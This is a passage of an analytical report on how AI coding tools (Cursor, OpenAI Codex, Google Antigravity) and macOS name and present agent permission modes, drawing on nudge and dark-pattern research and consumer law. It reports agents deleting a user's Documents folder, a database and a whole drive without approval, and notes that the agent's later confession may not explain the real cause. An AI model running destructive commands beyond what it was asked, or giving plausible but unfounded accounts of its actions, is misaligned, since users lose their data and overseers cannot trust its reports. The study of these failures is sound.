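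The names of Cursor's extra protections have caused similar trouble. In *Critical incident*, a user reported that the agent had gone outside its project and deleted their Documents folder. Staff explained that "External-File Protection" covered the agent's editing tools but not terminal commands such as rm. Users who had turned it on had good reason to expect broader protection.

### A ticked box in the approval prompt

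Gomes and McPeak wrote at launch that Auto-review was the default for new users and that existing users could turn it on in the settings. Cursor's launch post, *Auto-review Run Mode*, called it "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary." The post told people who wanted strict control to stay with Allowlist, so an existing user who read this and changed nothing was following Cursor's advice.

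Soon afterwards, approval prompts began to carry a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", already ticked. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux reported the effect of this box in a version built on 18 June 2026. With the mode set to Allowlist, the agent asked to run a command, and the user clicked Run, leaving the box ticked. Cursor ran the command and also switched the user's mode to Auto-review for all later work. The agent then ran further commands without asking.

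The post said that Cursor should never tick the box in advance, should state in the label that the box overrides the user's settings, and arguably should not show it at all to someone who has deliberately chosen Allowlist. It also warned that companies might stop using Cursor if it did not respect their security settings.

Staff replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" to introduce the new mode. They conceded that ticking it in advance and letting one approval change a global setting "isn't clear enough on consent". They defended the mode itself as low-risk because anything unknown or risky would still go through the allowlist, the sandbox and the reviewer. Cursor's guide describes these as a sequence in which a command usually meets only one of the three, though the reply's wording suggests that all three apply. The reply also said that users could refuse by unticking the box once,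 which Cursor would remember, or by choosing "Stop suggesting Auto-review" from a menu.

In a second complaint, titled *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported that the editor had been running commands without approval since 30 June and that one command had deleted a database. The user had set the mode back to Allowlist at least ten times, but it returned to Auto-review each time. Staff replied that the setting was being saved correctly, but that the ticked box switched it back to Auto-review whenever the user clicked Run or pressed Enter.

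If that explanation is right, Cursor counted unticking the box as a refusal but didn't count reversing the change in the settings, even ten times. That would explain the change of mode, but not the deletion of the database. The report doesn't show which command deleted the database, or whether the reviewer approved that command or the sandbox let it through. The user might have approved the same command if asked.

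Another member of staff then defended the box more fully, saying that Cursor had designed it that way deliberately because Auto-review "is safer for most people who are on Allowlist today" and click Run on every command without thinking. Staff also said the company was looking at how the prompt behaved. The last person to post could not find the box, which may mean that Cursor had changed it or that it did not appear for everyone.

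### Why a tick changes what people choose

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort. People may read it as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do. They may also treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size (loss aversion).

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared uptake of an option when it was selected in advance (opt-out) and when people had to select it themselves (opt-in). Preselection raised uptake by an average of d = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. If 30% of Cursor's Allowlist users would have ticked an empty box, a 27-point increase would mean that about 57% would leave a pre-ticked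 box ticked.

The results varied widely around that average, however. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices. They also worked better when the design implied a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo, but the effort needed to opt out made no measurable difference. The findings on design and effort are tentative, because two coders judged the designs afterwards and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out.

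Cursor's box only partly fits the theory. The tick implies a recommendation from the product's maker. But unticking it takes little effort, just one click, and loss aversion should have favoured Allowlist, which these users already had. Much of the box's effect probably came from its position, because users were deciding whether to run a command and may not have noticed that there was a second question.

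Quick decisions would make this worse, and a developer who has already approved dozens of commands that day doesn't spend long on the next one. In four experiments and four pilot studies, White et al. (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that the default had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide. When they had more time, the advantage was trivial or absent.

Researchers also disagree about whether published studies exaggerate the effect of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any option. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so an average of published results can be too high. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, with the largest effects for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults. *No evidence for nudging after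 adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that estimates the distortion from selective publication, which cut the average to d = 0.04. It found the evidence inconclusive for the group that includes defaults.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for the same problem and concluded the opposite, that studies with large effects were missing. Filling the apparent gaps raised their estimate to 0.80. But they inferred those gaps from lopsidedness in a plot of results, a method that is unreliable when the true effects differ as much as these do. Maier and colleagues' average mixes defaults with reminders and information labels, and some nudges can work well even if the average is near zero. The ticked box probably influenced some people, but the 27-point figure is too uncertain to apply to Cursor. The company could replace the estimate with a count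 of how many people left the box ticked and how many later changed back.

### Nudge or dark pattern?

Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things they did not mean to do. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) defines them as designs that benefit the service and lead users to unintended and potentially harmful decisions. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) puts more emphasis on the designer, who knowingly confuses users, obstructs their preferences or manipulates them.

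Luguri and Strahilevitz also measured how well such designs work. They told almost 2,000 American adults that they had been signed up for a data-protection plan that would cost money after a free period. A control group could accept or decline on one screen, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns. Their first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and to decline, they had to say that they did not want to protect their data. In this group, 25.8% accepted. In a third group, people who kept declining also had to sit through timed screens about identity theft and answer a confusing question. Of the whole group, 41.9% accepted. In a second experiment, the researchers tested the techniques separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective.

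The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one caused little backlash. A few forum threads are therefore weak evidence of how many Cursor users the box moved against their wishes, since people who have been mildly steered may not complain. The experiment's acceptance rates don't apply to Cursor, because the experiment sold a dubious service, while Auto-review costs nothing extra and may protect the user.

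The earlier definition of a dark pattern starts with steering, and Cursor's staff confirmed that the box steers users when they called it a nudge. The label "Enable Auto-review" also fails to inform users properly, because it omits that the change replaces the mode they chose and lasts beyond the command on the screen. The staff's concession about consent amounts to much the same criticism.

Users could untick the box or change the setting back, but this helped less if they did not know why the mode kept changing, as with the user who changed it back ten times.

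The hardest thing to establish is what users would have chosen with full information. The people who complained would have kept Allowlist. Others might have switched gladly, and for them the box was a poorly explained shortcut. The box therefore worked as a dark pattern on people who had chosen Allowlist to keep control, but nobody has published what share of the users who saw it they were. The definition by Mathur and colleagues also includes benefit to the company and harm to users. Cursor plausibly gains from the switch, as Anthropic does from auto mode, but the evidence of harm, the deleted database, is one person's account with an unclear cause.

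The best defence of the box is that many users don't read permission prompts carefully. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated their care, given how few dangerous commands the testers in the Anthropic study caught. For someone who approves everything, Allowlist's prompts provide no real check, and a sandbox with an automated reviewer would be an improvement.

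An invented example shows how strong this defence could be. Suppose that 1,000 Allowlist users each meet one dangerous command. Of these, 800 click Run on nearly everything and stop one dangerous command in ten. The other 200 read carefully and stop nine in ten, so together the 1,000 users stop 260. If Auto-review stops seven in ten and the pre-ticked box moves everyone to it, the total rises to 700, although only 140 of the careful users' commands are stopped instead of 180. If Cursor instead asks openly and the careful users all decline, the total beats 700 only if at least 92% of the others accept. People who click without reading may not accept at that rate, so asking for clear consent could make users less safe overall.

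The defence depends on how well Auto-review stops dangerous actions, and Cursor has published little about that. Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it sees and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review include an interruption, but both figures measure convenience. The team tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work, along with invented attacks, but the article doesn't report what share of dangerous actions got through. If Auto-review stopped only two in ten dangerous actions in the example above, moving everyone to it would reduce the total from 260 to 200.

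Even if the mode is much better than that, the defence supports recommending it to inattentive users more than overriding attentive ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. Cursor could have respected that preference by treating a return to Allowlist as a refusal. It could also have asked on a separate screen that requires an answer, which Jachimowicz and colleagues mention as an alternative to defaults.

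### Consent in European and American law

European law restricts pre-ticked boxes, but mostly in areas that do not cover agents' permissions. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a clear affirmative act for consent to the use of personal data, and its preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes. In the *Planet49* case (2019), the EU's highest court held that a pre-ticked box could not give valid consent to cookies. The Consumer Rights Directive protects consumers from extra charges that a seller adds through a preselected option. By the standard in *Planet49*, clicking Run beside a pre-ticked box would not count as consent to Auto-review. But the box changed who approves commands and added no charge.

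The best argument for applying the cookie rule is that it covers access to information stored on a user's device, and Auto-review's reviewer, which runs on Cursor's servers, can read files on the user's machine. The rule exempts access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested, so Cursor could argue that the reviewer is part of such a service. That argument would be weaker for a user who never meant to turn Auto-review on.

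Broader EU rules against manipulation also have gaps here. The Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and a code editor is probably not one. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers, which would include a hobbyist but not a developer using Cursor for work.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any product. It obtained $245 million from Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, over button layouts that led players into unwanted purchases. To call the pre-ticked box unfair, the Commission would have to show substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Cursor could point to the option to untick the box and to the added protection for careless users. A claim of deception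 looks more promising, because it would depend on whether the label misled reasonable users about something that mattered to them. California's ruling on Tesla's "Autopilot" similarly depended on what a name led drivers to believe. California's privacy law also does not count agreement obtained through a dark pattern as consent, but that rule applies to personal information.

Companies have a more direct remedy. Cursor's team settings override individual ones, so an administrator who wants people to approve commands themselves can remove Auto-review from the menu.

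## "Full access" in OpenAI Codex and on the Mac

Anthropic and Cursor renamed their modes over time, while OpenAI uses several names at once for much the same mode, depending on where the user looks. Its coding agent, Codex, works in the ChatGPT desktop app, in code editors and on the command line. In each, the user can remove the limits on files and networks, along with nearly all approval prompts.

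| Where the user finds it | Name | Mentions reach | Mentions approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions menu | Full access | Yes | No |
| Configuration file | danger-full-access | Yes | No |
| Command line, long form | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` | Yes | Yes |
| Command line, short form | `--yolo` | No | No |

The long command-line option is the only name that covers both changes, and its nickname leaves both out. The words "danger" and "dangerously" appear where experienced users work, while people who choose from the menu, who may not be programmers, see the mildest name. OpenAI calls the same combination "Dangerous full access" in its developer guide, *Agent approvals & security*, and advises against it.

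People who select Full access from the desktop app's menu do get a written warning. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, the mode doesn't appear in that menu until the user enables it in the settings. The text there says that ChatGPT will be able, without approval, to edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, and that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior". This warning is more useful than the word "danger" because it names both the actions and the harms. But enabling the mode only adds it to the menu, so a user may read the warning weeks before selecting the mode for a folder of irreplaceable files.

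### Two controls behind one menu

Codex has a sandbox mode, which sets what the agent can access, and a separate approval policy, which sets when it must ask the user. In the "read-only" sandbox mode, the agent can read files but not change them. In "workspace-write", it can also change files in the current project folder and some temporary folders. The "danger-full-access" mode removes the sandbox. Under the default approval policy, "on-request", the agent asks before going outside the sandbox, for example to use the internet or edit a file outside those folders. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

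Because users can combine these settings, they can tell little about the risk from one alarming word. Although "never" sounds reckless, an agent with that setting cannot change any files if it is also set to "read-only". "On-request" sounds careful, but combining it with "danger-full-access" removes the boundaries that the agent would ask to cross. "Danger-full-access" therefore also removes most of the prompts, though its name refers only to what the agent can reach.

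The menu's most cautious option, "Ask for approval", combines "workspace-write" with "on-request", so Codex edits files and runs routine commands in the workspace without asking. In the earlier example, it could run dedupe.py and delete the survey answers in "old_data" without a prompt, since both are inside the project folder. In the forum thread *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a user looked for a setting that would make Codex ask before each edit but couldn't find one. OpenAI has also withdrawn "untrusted", a stricter policy that asked before running commands that could change something. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, an article on a blog about Codex, says this happened in a version released on 20 August 2026.

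OpenAI's defaults partly make up for this. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, meaning that a program such as Git keeps earlier versions of the files. If so, it recommends "workspace-write", and if not, "read-only". Unlike most defaults, this one depends on what the user could lose. Even in "workspace-write", the sandbox stops the agent from changing Git's stored history. But Git stores only the files a user has told it to store, and people often leave data files out, so the survey answers could still disappear from a folder that passed the check.

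### "Full Auto" was narrower than it sounded

Earlier versions of the command-line tool had a single scale of three modes, described in PromptLayer's *Codex approval mode*. "Suggest" asked before every edit and command. "Auto Edit" edited files without asking but asked before running commands. "Full Auto" did both without asking, but inside a sandbox with controls on network access. FreeAcademy's *Approval Modes*, a lesson for new users, presents them as a spectrum from "ask me everything" to "handle it yourself".

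That spectrum describes only how often the agent asks. The name "Full Auto" didn't indicate that the agent was still restricted, so the mode sounded broader than it was. The name could also mislead people later, because a user who learned that "Full Auto" was fairly well contained might expect the same of "Full access", which has no sandbox.

At least one specialist writer misunderstood the old name. *The --full-auto Deprecation* (2026) said the command-line option `--full-auto` gave the agent unrestricted access to files and the network. A month earlier, *Codex CLI Security Model* (2026), on the same blog, had correctly listed it as "workspace-write" with "on-request" approvals. OpenAI's documentation gives the same settings for a sample profile called "full_auto". The later article may have confused the option with `--yolo`. This is only one case, but the name is easy to misread in this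 way.

OpenAI deprecated `--full-auto` in version 0.128, around the start of May 2026, and removed it in a test release of version 0.152, some time after 20 August. By May it had no effect in interactive sessions, so the most autonomous-sounding of the three names gave users only the default permissions. "Suggest" and "Auto Edit" are no longer among OpenAI's presets either, although it is less clear when they disappeared.

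### Fewer prompts without more reach

In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, a mode in which an automated reviewer answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. The sandbox stays the same, so the mode changes who approves an action but not what the agent can reach without approval.

The name has the same weakness as Cursor's "Auto-review", because actions inside the sandbox run without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer saw the other 720. The deletion of "old_data" would have been among the 9,280 unreviewed actions. In the Chinese guide, the menu's name for this mode translates roughly as "approve for me", while the settings call it "Auto-review". The menu's name makes it clearer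 that someone else decides for the user, but it also suggests that every action will be approved.

Trębacz and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, say users switch to Full access because they are frustrated with prompts. In the default mode, Codex often has to wait for permission to make an ordinary network request or run a simple Python script, which can make long background sessions impossible. If this explanation is right, many people select Full access to stop the interruptions, though its name describes only the wider access they get as a side effect. Someone who only wants fewer prompts would be better served by Auto-review, but has to know that the two modes differ in what Codex can access.

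Other users stay in the default mode and write overly broad rules. Inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command that begins with "python". Such a rule removes a prompt in Claude Code's Manual mode, but in Codex it also lets the command run outside the sandbox. The agent could then write any script and run it with access to the rest of the computer, while the menu still showed "Ask for approval". One person had allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent start a second agent with no restrictions.

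Trębacz and colleagues don't say how large the minority was or how many people use Full access, and they were promoting an alternative to it. But the python rules came from OpenAI's own staff, who presumably understand sandboxes. If they write such rules anyway, better names alone will not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises newcomers to start with the default permissions and loosen them only for trusted projects or specific needs. That is sound advice, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

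### The "Elevated Risk" label

In *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026), OpenAI announced an "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. For Codex's network access, the company promised to explain what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

OpenAI's developer guide shows the label beside network access and "Dangerous full access". The label is warranted for network access because the sandbox normally limits what the agent can change, not what it can read. An agent that can read private files and use the internet could send the files' contents to someone else.

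However, the label has only one level. The permission settings show the same link, "Learn more about elevated risks", under both Auto-review and Full access. The sentences above the links describe very different risks: Auto-review "can make mistakes", while Full access can lead to data loss and leaks. But a user who notices only the repeated phrase could conclude that the two are about equally risky, although Auto-review keeps the sandbox and Full access removes it.

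OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once its safeguards are good enough for general use. The label therefore reflects the company's view of its own safeguards, and it will look the same on a throwaway machine as on a laptop signed in to an email account.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Apple uses "full" for a permission that covers only which data an app can reach. macOS, the Mac's operating system, shields private data from most apps, and Full Disk Access lifts that protection for one app. The app can then read, change, delete and export all the files on the Mac, including messages, emails and photos, without asking, according to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*. *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) notes that ordinary file permissions still apply, so the access is not quite complete.

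Codex's Full access mode does not override macOS's own permissions. In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), a Mac developer describes adding code to an unsandboxed app to see whether it could read the Messages database. macOS blocked it. macOS should block Codex in Full access mode too, although OpenAI's settings text mentions "any file on your computer".

An agent on the command line may get past the block more easily. macOS traces a request back through the chain of programs behind it, so an agent started from the Terminal app can use whatever access Terminal has. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, says he gave Terminal Full Disk Access to avoid permission requests when navigating drives. If a user did this years ago, an agent started from Terminal could now read their messages without the user ever having decided to allow it.

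Agents that handle personal data request Full Disk Access because macOS has long lacked a narrower permission for much of that data. Muse, Meta's personal agent, needs Full Disk Access to read messages. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) gives a developer's example, the spam filter SpamSieve, which needs only the user's mail but also gets access to their messages and browsing history.

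The issue came to public attention in September 2026, when Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had read private messages without permission. Meta disputed this. Reece concluded that Muse should not have been able to read them unless Aten had allowed it, while Aten maintained that he had declined to connect Messages. If he did turn on Full Disk Access at some point, the case would show how much a user's understanding of a permission can differ from what the operating system allows under it. The facts are too unclear to draw that conclusion with confidence.

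Apple announced stricter controls on 2 October, and *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* (Bell, 2026) reported the announcement the same day. The company wrote that some developers were exposing people's data without their full understanding, and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable.

The details followed on 16 November with a test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new steps. When a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders". To grant full access, the user clicks "Bypass System Protections", a red OK button for each type of data, and "Turn On Full Disk Access", then enters a password and clicks "Modify Settings". The dialog warns that "your Mac will no longer be able to keep your data private and secure". Apps that already have the permission keep it, so a user who has already given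 it to Terminal will not see these steps or the warning.

Apple has kept the name "Full Disk Access", which describes what the app gains, but has given the button a blunter label, "Bypass System Protections", which describes what the user gives up. Apple changed the label, the default and the number of clicks together, so even a sharp fall in use would not show which change caused it.

Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, expects experienced users to click "happily" through the new screens for Codex or Claude, while others gain a way to limit an agent to certain folders. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, worries that the screens make ordinary apps look like malware, which could weaken the warning for apps that deserve it. Apple reduces that problem by letting backup software apply for an exemption.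 It also exempts its own assistant, Siri, from the process, so it has a commercial reason to make rival agents look risky.

The folder option limits the damage even when the user misjudges the app, which a warning can't do. But Tsai points out that an app can't specify to macOS which folders it needs or check which ones it has. The user has to look up the necessary folders in the app's instructions, and Apple suggests contacting the developer if in doubt. Some people will find it quicker to use the red buttons than to do this.

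Apple's other new name, "System & App Protection Override", is harder to understand. The permission lets one app operate others. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, found it confusing even as a developer, partly because Apple uses the word "control" for three different permissions. While an app is using this permission, a reminder appears in the menu bar. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that several early testers found no way to dismiss the reminder and one called it "super annoying", especially for apps that already had permission. Still, the reminder alerts users while an app is using its access, which a warning in the settings cannot do.

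### A warning or an upgrade?

In everyday English, "full" often marks the better product, as in the full version of a program after a limited trial. A user who reads "Full access" this way may see the other modes as incomplete. Adding "danger" makes that reading less likely, but OpenAI leaves the word out of the menu. OpenClaw, another agent tool, calls its mode without prompts just "full", according to its *Permission modes*.

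The word "full" also means different things in different products. In "Full Auto" it meant freedom to act inside a sandbox. In OpenClaw it means running commands without prompts, and in Full Disk Access it means reaching more files. Codex's "Full access" both widens the agent's reach and removes prompts. Experience with one product can therefore mislead users about another.

The mistaken article about `--full-auto` suggests that "full" can sound powerful, which can attract people as well as worry them. Ratings of risk alone would miss the attraction. To measure it, researchers could run a two-name experiment like the one suggested for Claude Code's flag. They could show one group a mode called "Full access" and another group the same mode called "No limits, no approval", then ask both which mode they would expect to find only in the paid version. If people pick the mode more often when it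 is called "Full access", they are reading that name as an upgrade, even if they also rate it as risky.

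## Google Antigravity: the setup screen and "Turbo" mode

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, on 18 November 2025. Codex users find "Full access" in a menu, but new Antigravity users had to choose a mode on the setup screen, before the agent had done any work for them. Nine days after the release, a user with the "Turbo" setting on reportedly lost everything on one of his drives.

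### Four presets

According to a walkthrough by the software company Altamira, the setup screen offered four presets, each combining a policy for terminal commands with a policy for reviewing the agent's plans. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* defined three command policies: "Off", "Auto" and "Turbo". Agentpedia, a community site about coding agents, matched "Auto" and "Turbo" to presets.

| Preset | What happens to a terminal command |
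|---|---|
| Agent-driven development | It runs, unless it is on the user's deny list ("Turbo") |
| Agent-assisted development (recommended) | The agent decides whether to run it or ask first ("Auto") |
| Review-driven development | The user approves it first |
| Custom configuration | The user picks the policy |

"Auto" gave weaker protection in Antigravity than in Claude Code, because Google's definition mentioned no second model and let the agent decide whether to ask the user before running a command. An agent that mistakes a whole drive for a temporary folder may also misjudge whether it needs to ask.

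The preset names describe how the user and the agent divide the work. "Agent-assisted development" sounds like a person writing code with some help, although the agent does much of the work and decides when to consult the person. "Agent-driven development" sounds like the same arrangement with more help. A newcomer can't tell from either name that commands can run without anyone's approval, or which files those commands can reach. By 2026 the screen was titled "How do you want to use Antigravity", according to *Google Antigravity*, part of the documentation for Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit. That reads as a question about working style, and someone who likes to work fast has no reason to think about backups when answering it.

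### Benefits on one screen, harms on another

*Forced Descent* (2025), a report on the tool by the security company Mindgard, quotes Google's tutorial, which recommended agent-assisted development as "a good balance" because the agent could make a decision and come back to the user for approval. This is framing by emphasis, because it leaves out that the agent may decide not to come back. Mindgard found that the agent did not always ask.

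Google did warn about harm elsewhere. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by another security company, PromptArmor, describes a notice about data theft that users saw when they first opened the program. When they opened a folder of code, a dialog asked whether they trusted its authors and warned that the files' content might lead the agent to take unsafe actions, causing data loss or theft.

A person opening their own project would naturally say yes, since they wrote it. The dialog presented the danger as coming from other people's files and did not mention that the agent might delete the wrong folder. It also gave users little choice, since Mindgard found that the agent never finished loading if they answered no.

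### What "recommended" told a newcomer

People often read a default as advice, and the word "recommended" makes the advice explicit. But users could not tell from the word alone whom Google had in mind, and other writers specified an audience themselves. Coding Blocks, a programming school, wrote that the preset was recommended "for most users", and Agentpedia marked it "Recommended for beginners" in its tutorial.

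Beginners might benefit from letting the agent decide when to ask, because they are less able to judge a command. But they are also less likely to have a backup. Whether the preset suited them depended on how reliably the agent asked before doing something dangerous, and Google's settings page had no figure for that.

Google then changed its recommendation. A user's installation guide, also called *Google Antigravity*, lists the options in Google's tutorial as of 6 May 2026. By then, Google had removed agent-assisted development from the list, added a "Secure mode" and made "Review-driven development" the recommended choice. Flutter gives the same advice and explains that the user approves each command. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* tells readers to choose review-driven development "for now", which makes the stricter mode sound like a temporary step for beginners.

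So two new users who followed Google's advice six months apart got different protection. Google made the change after the drive deletion, but may have had other reasons for it.

### Speed or oversight?

"Turbo" mode saves time by running commands without waiting for the user's approval. It does not make the model or the computer any faster. The name describes the gain in speed but omits that the user gives up the chance to review commands before they run.

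The other two labels add to this impression. "Off", "Auto" and "Turbo" sound like settings in order of increasing power. "Off" was accurate, since it stopped commands from running automatically, but the word usually suggests going without something, and here it named the most protective option.

Google warned on its settings page that letting the agent open files outside the project could expose secrets, but it gave no such warning for Turbo. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* describes Turbo as a mode for power users who are confident that the AI knows what it is doing. The name doesn't indicate that the mode is meant for them, and Google advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals.

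Turbo's one stated protection, the deny list, helped only people who knew what to put on it. Flutter suggests requiring approval for rm. A Windows user would also have to think of rmdir, which removes folders. According to Google's documentation, list entries match whole words. By that rule, an entry for rm would not stop rmdir.

### The wiped drive

Most of what is known about the deletion comes from the user. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who said he was not a developer. He was using Antigravity to build a program to sort photos into folders by rating. According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, the program's server had to be restarted, which meant deleting its cache (temporary files that a program can recreate). Tassos asked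 the agent to do this.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the date as 27 November 2025 and the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The "/s" option deletes a folder and everything inside it, "/q" turns off Windows' own confirmation prompt, and "d:\" is the whole D: drive. The files bypassed the recycle bin and recovery software failed, but Tassos had copies of most of them on another drive.

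Tassos then asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything on the drive. It replied that he had not, and that it had aimed the command at the drive instead of the project folder. Several news sites quoted this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whether or not the account is true. Tassos had not asked the agent to empty the drive, but with Turbo on, he had let it run commands without asking him first, so it could delete the files without his approval. The agent's answer did not mention this.

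A Google spokesperson told The Register that the company knew of the report and was investigating, but did not confirm the command, the mode or the cause.

It is also unclear why the command could reach the whole drive. Google's settings page said that, by default, the agent could access only the project's files and its own application folder. Mindgard found that this default did not stop the agent from writing elsewhere. If Tassos had left that default unchanged, his case suggests the same weakness, and even a careful reader of the settings would have underestimated the risk.

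Reddit users blamed Tassos for choosing Turbo. He accepted part of the responsibility, but argued that Google was also responsible because it had built a tool with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. He wrote that "the only option should be OFF" if such a mistake was possible at all (PiunikaWeb, 2025). He also said that the setup process had never suggested precautions such as a backup or a container. This is compatible with the trust dialog that Mindgard quotes, which mentioned data loss but not how to prepare for it.

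Users have since claimed similar losses on Google's forum. In *CRITICAL BUG*, one person says that the agent wiped a C: drive on 21 July 2026 after being told to delete the session's working folders. The user first wrote that the command ran without asking for confirmation, but later wrote that the agent frequently asked for permission and that long, smooth runs condition users to click "approve". If this user approved the deletion, the case is better evidence about habituation than about the effect of a mode's name. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, another user claims to have lost the C: drive twice.

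### What an accident can reveal about a label

If Tassos's account is right, a single mistaken command in Turbo mode could destroy a whole drive. Users could not have learned this from the mode's name or Google's definition of it. But like other incident reports, his does not show how often this happens, or whether it happens more often in Turbo than in "Auto".

The case also does not show that Tassos would have chosen differently if the mode had another name. The news reports do not explain why he turned Turbo on, or whether he did so by picking "Agent-driven development" at setup. He may have thought that Turbo made the agent faster, in which case a clearer name could have prevented the misunderstanding. Or he may have known that commands would run without approval but thought a disaster too unlikely to worry about, or he may have disliked the prompts.

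Accidents of this kind would happen under any of these explanations, as long as people use the mode, so we can't use them to determine which is right. The 290 reports about agents and files discussed earlier include cases from "YOLO mode", a name that at least implies recklessness.

Renaming Turbo might not save many drives, even if the new name changed which mode people chose. Suppose that 100,000 people use Turbo and that the agent tries to wipe a drive for 100 of them. Google gives the mode a name that makes the risk clearer, and 30% of users switch to approval prompts, so 30 of those 100 people now see the command before it runs. If they refuse it as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's study refused dangerous commands (13.6%), about four drives are saved. If they refuse it 90% of the time, 27 are saved. If the same people had instead switched to a sandbox that reliably confines commands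 to the project folder, all 30 drives would be safe, no matter how carelessly people read prompts.

The most useful missing evidence is what users believe when they switch on Turbo mode. Google could ask a sample of them at that moment which files a mistaken command could delete and whether the agent would ask first. Interviews after a loss are less reliable because people who know the outcome tend to misremember what they expected. If most users answered correctly, a more explicit name would do little to improve their understanding. If many were wrong, Google could use the two-name experiment suggested for Claude Code's flag to test whether better wording corrects the belief and whether people then choose differently.

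### Old names with new meanings

Google has renamed the settings several times since the launch. By 28 February 2026, the option that runs commands automatically was called "Always Proceed", as the forum post *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* shows. From that name, users can at least tell that the agent won't stop. But Google already used the same phrase for skipping review of the agent's plans, so it now covered both reading fewer plans and letting almost any command run.

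In May, users complained in *Antigravity 2.0.3* that a setting called "Agent Security" kept returning to "Full Access" after they had chosen a stricter option. One user checked and reported that the program had saved the right choice but displayed the wrong one. If so, the label overstated the risk, and people worried about access the agent did not have.

In July, x43 made the opposite complaint in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, reporting that the agent kept asking for permission with Turbo on. A reply advised setting "Agent security mode" to "Full access" and terminal commands to "Always Proceed", then allowing every website and every command outside the sandbox. It explained that "Sandboxed" mode would still require review for anything outside trusted folders, but didn't explain what could go wrong without that review. The advice may have suited x43, who had said that the agent was already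 in an isolated environment, but someone working on an ordinary laptop could find the thread and follow the same steps without noticing that condition.

By 30 October 2026 the main Antigravity app had four new presets, which Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept* describes from Google's documentation.

| Preset | Terminal commands | Files the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Request Review | The user approves each one; no sandbox | The project |
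| Default | They run freely in a sandbox; the user approves any that need to leave it | The project and temporary folders |
| Auto (Preview) | They run freely in a sandbox; an automated reviewer checks any that need to leave it | The project and temporary folders |
| Turbo | They run without restriction; no sandbox | All files |

"Auto" now uses a sandbox and a separate reviewer, whereas in 2025 it let the agent decide for itself. At launch, "Turbo" covered only terminal commands, and access to files outside the project was a separate setting. "Turbo" now includes that access and also lets the agent use websites and connected services without asking. A user who learned these names in 2025 might think "Auto" is riskier than it now is and not realize how much more "Turbo" allows.

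The new sandbox would probably have helped Tassos more than a new name. In the Default preset, a command to empty the D: drive would have needed access outside the sandbox, so Antigravity should have asked first, but in Turbo the command would still run.

The new text only partly describes the consequences. According to Agentpedia, Google labels "Always Proceed" as "high autonomy, high risk" and calls the equivalent command-line setting "highest risk". These labels indicate the level of risk but not what a user could lose. The command-line version also has a flag called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so Google, like OpenAI, uses its most alarming name where experienced users are most likely to see it.

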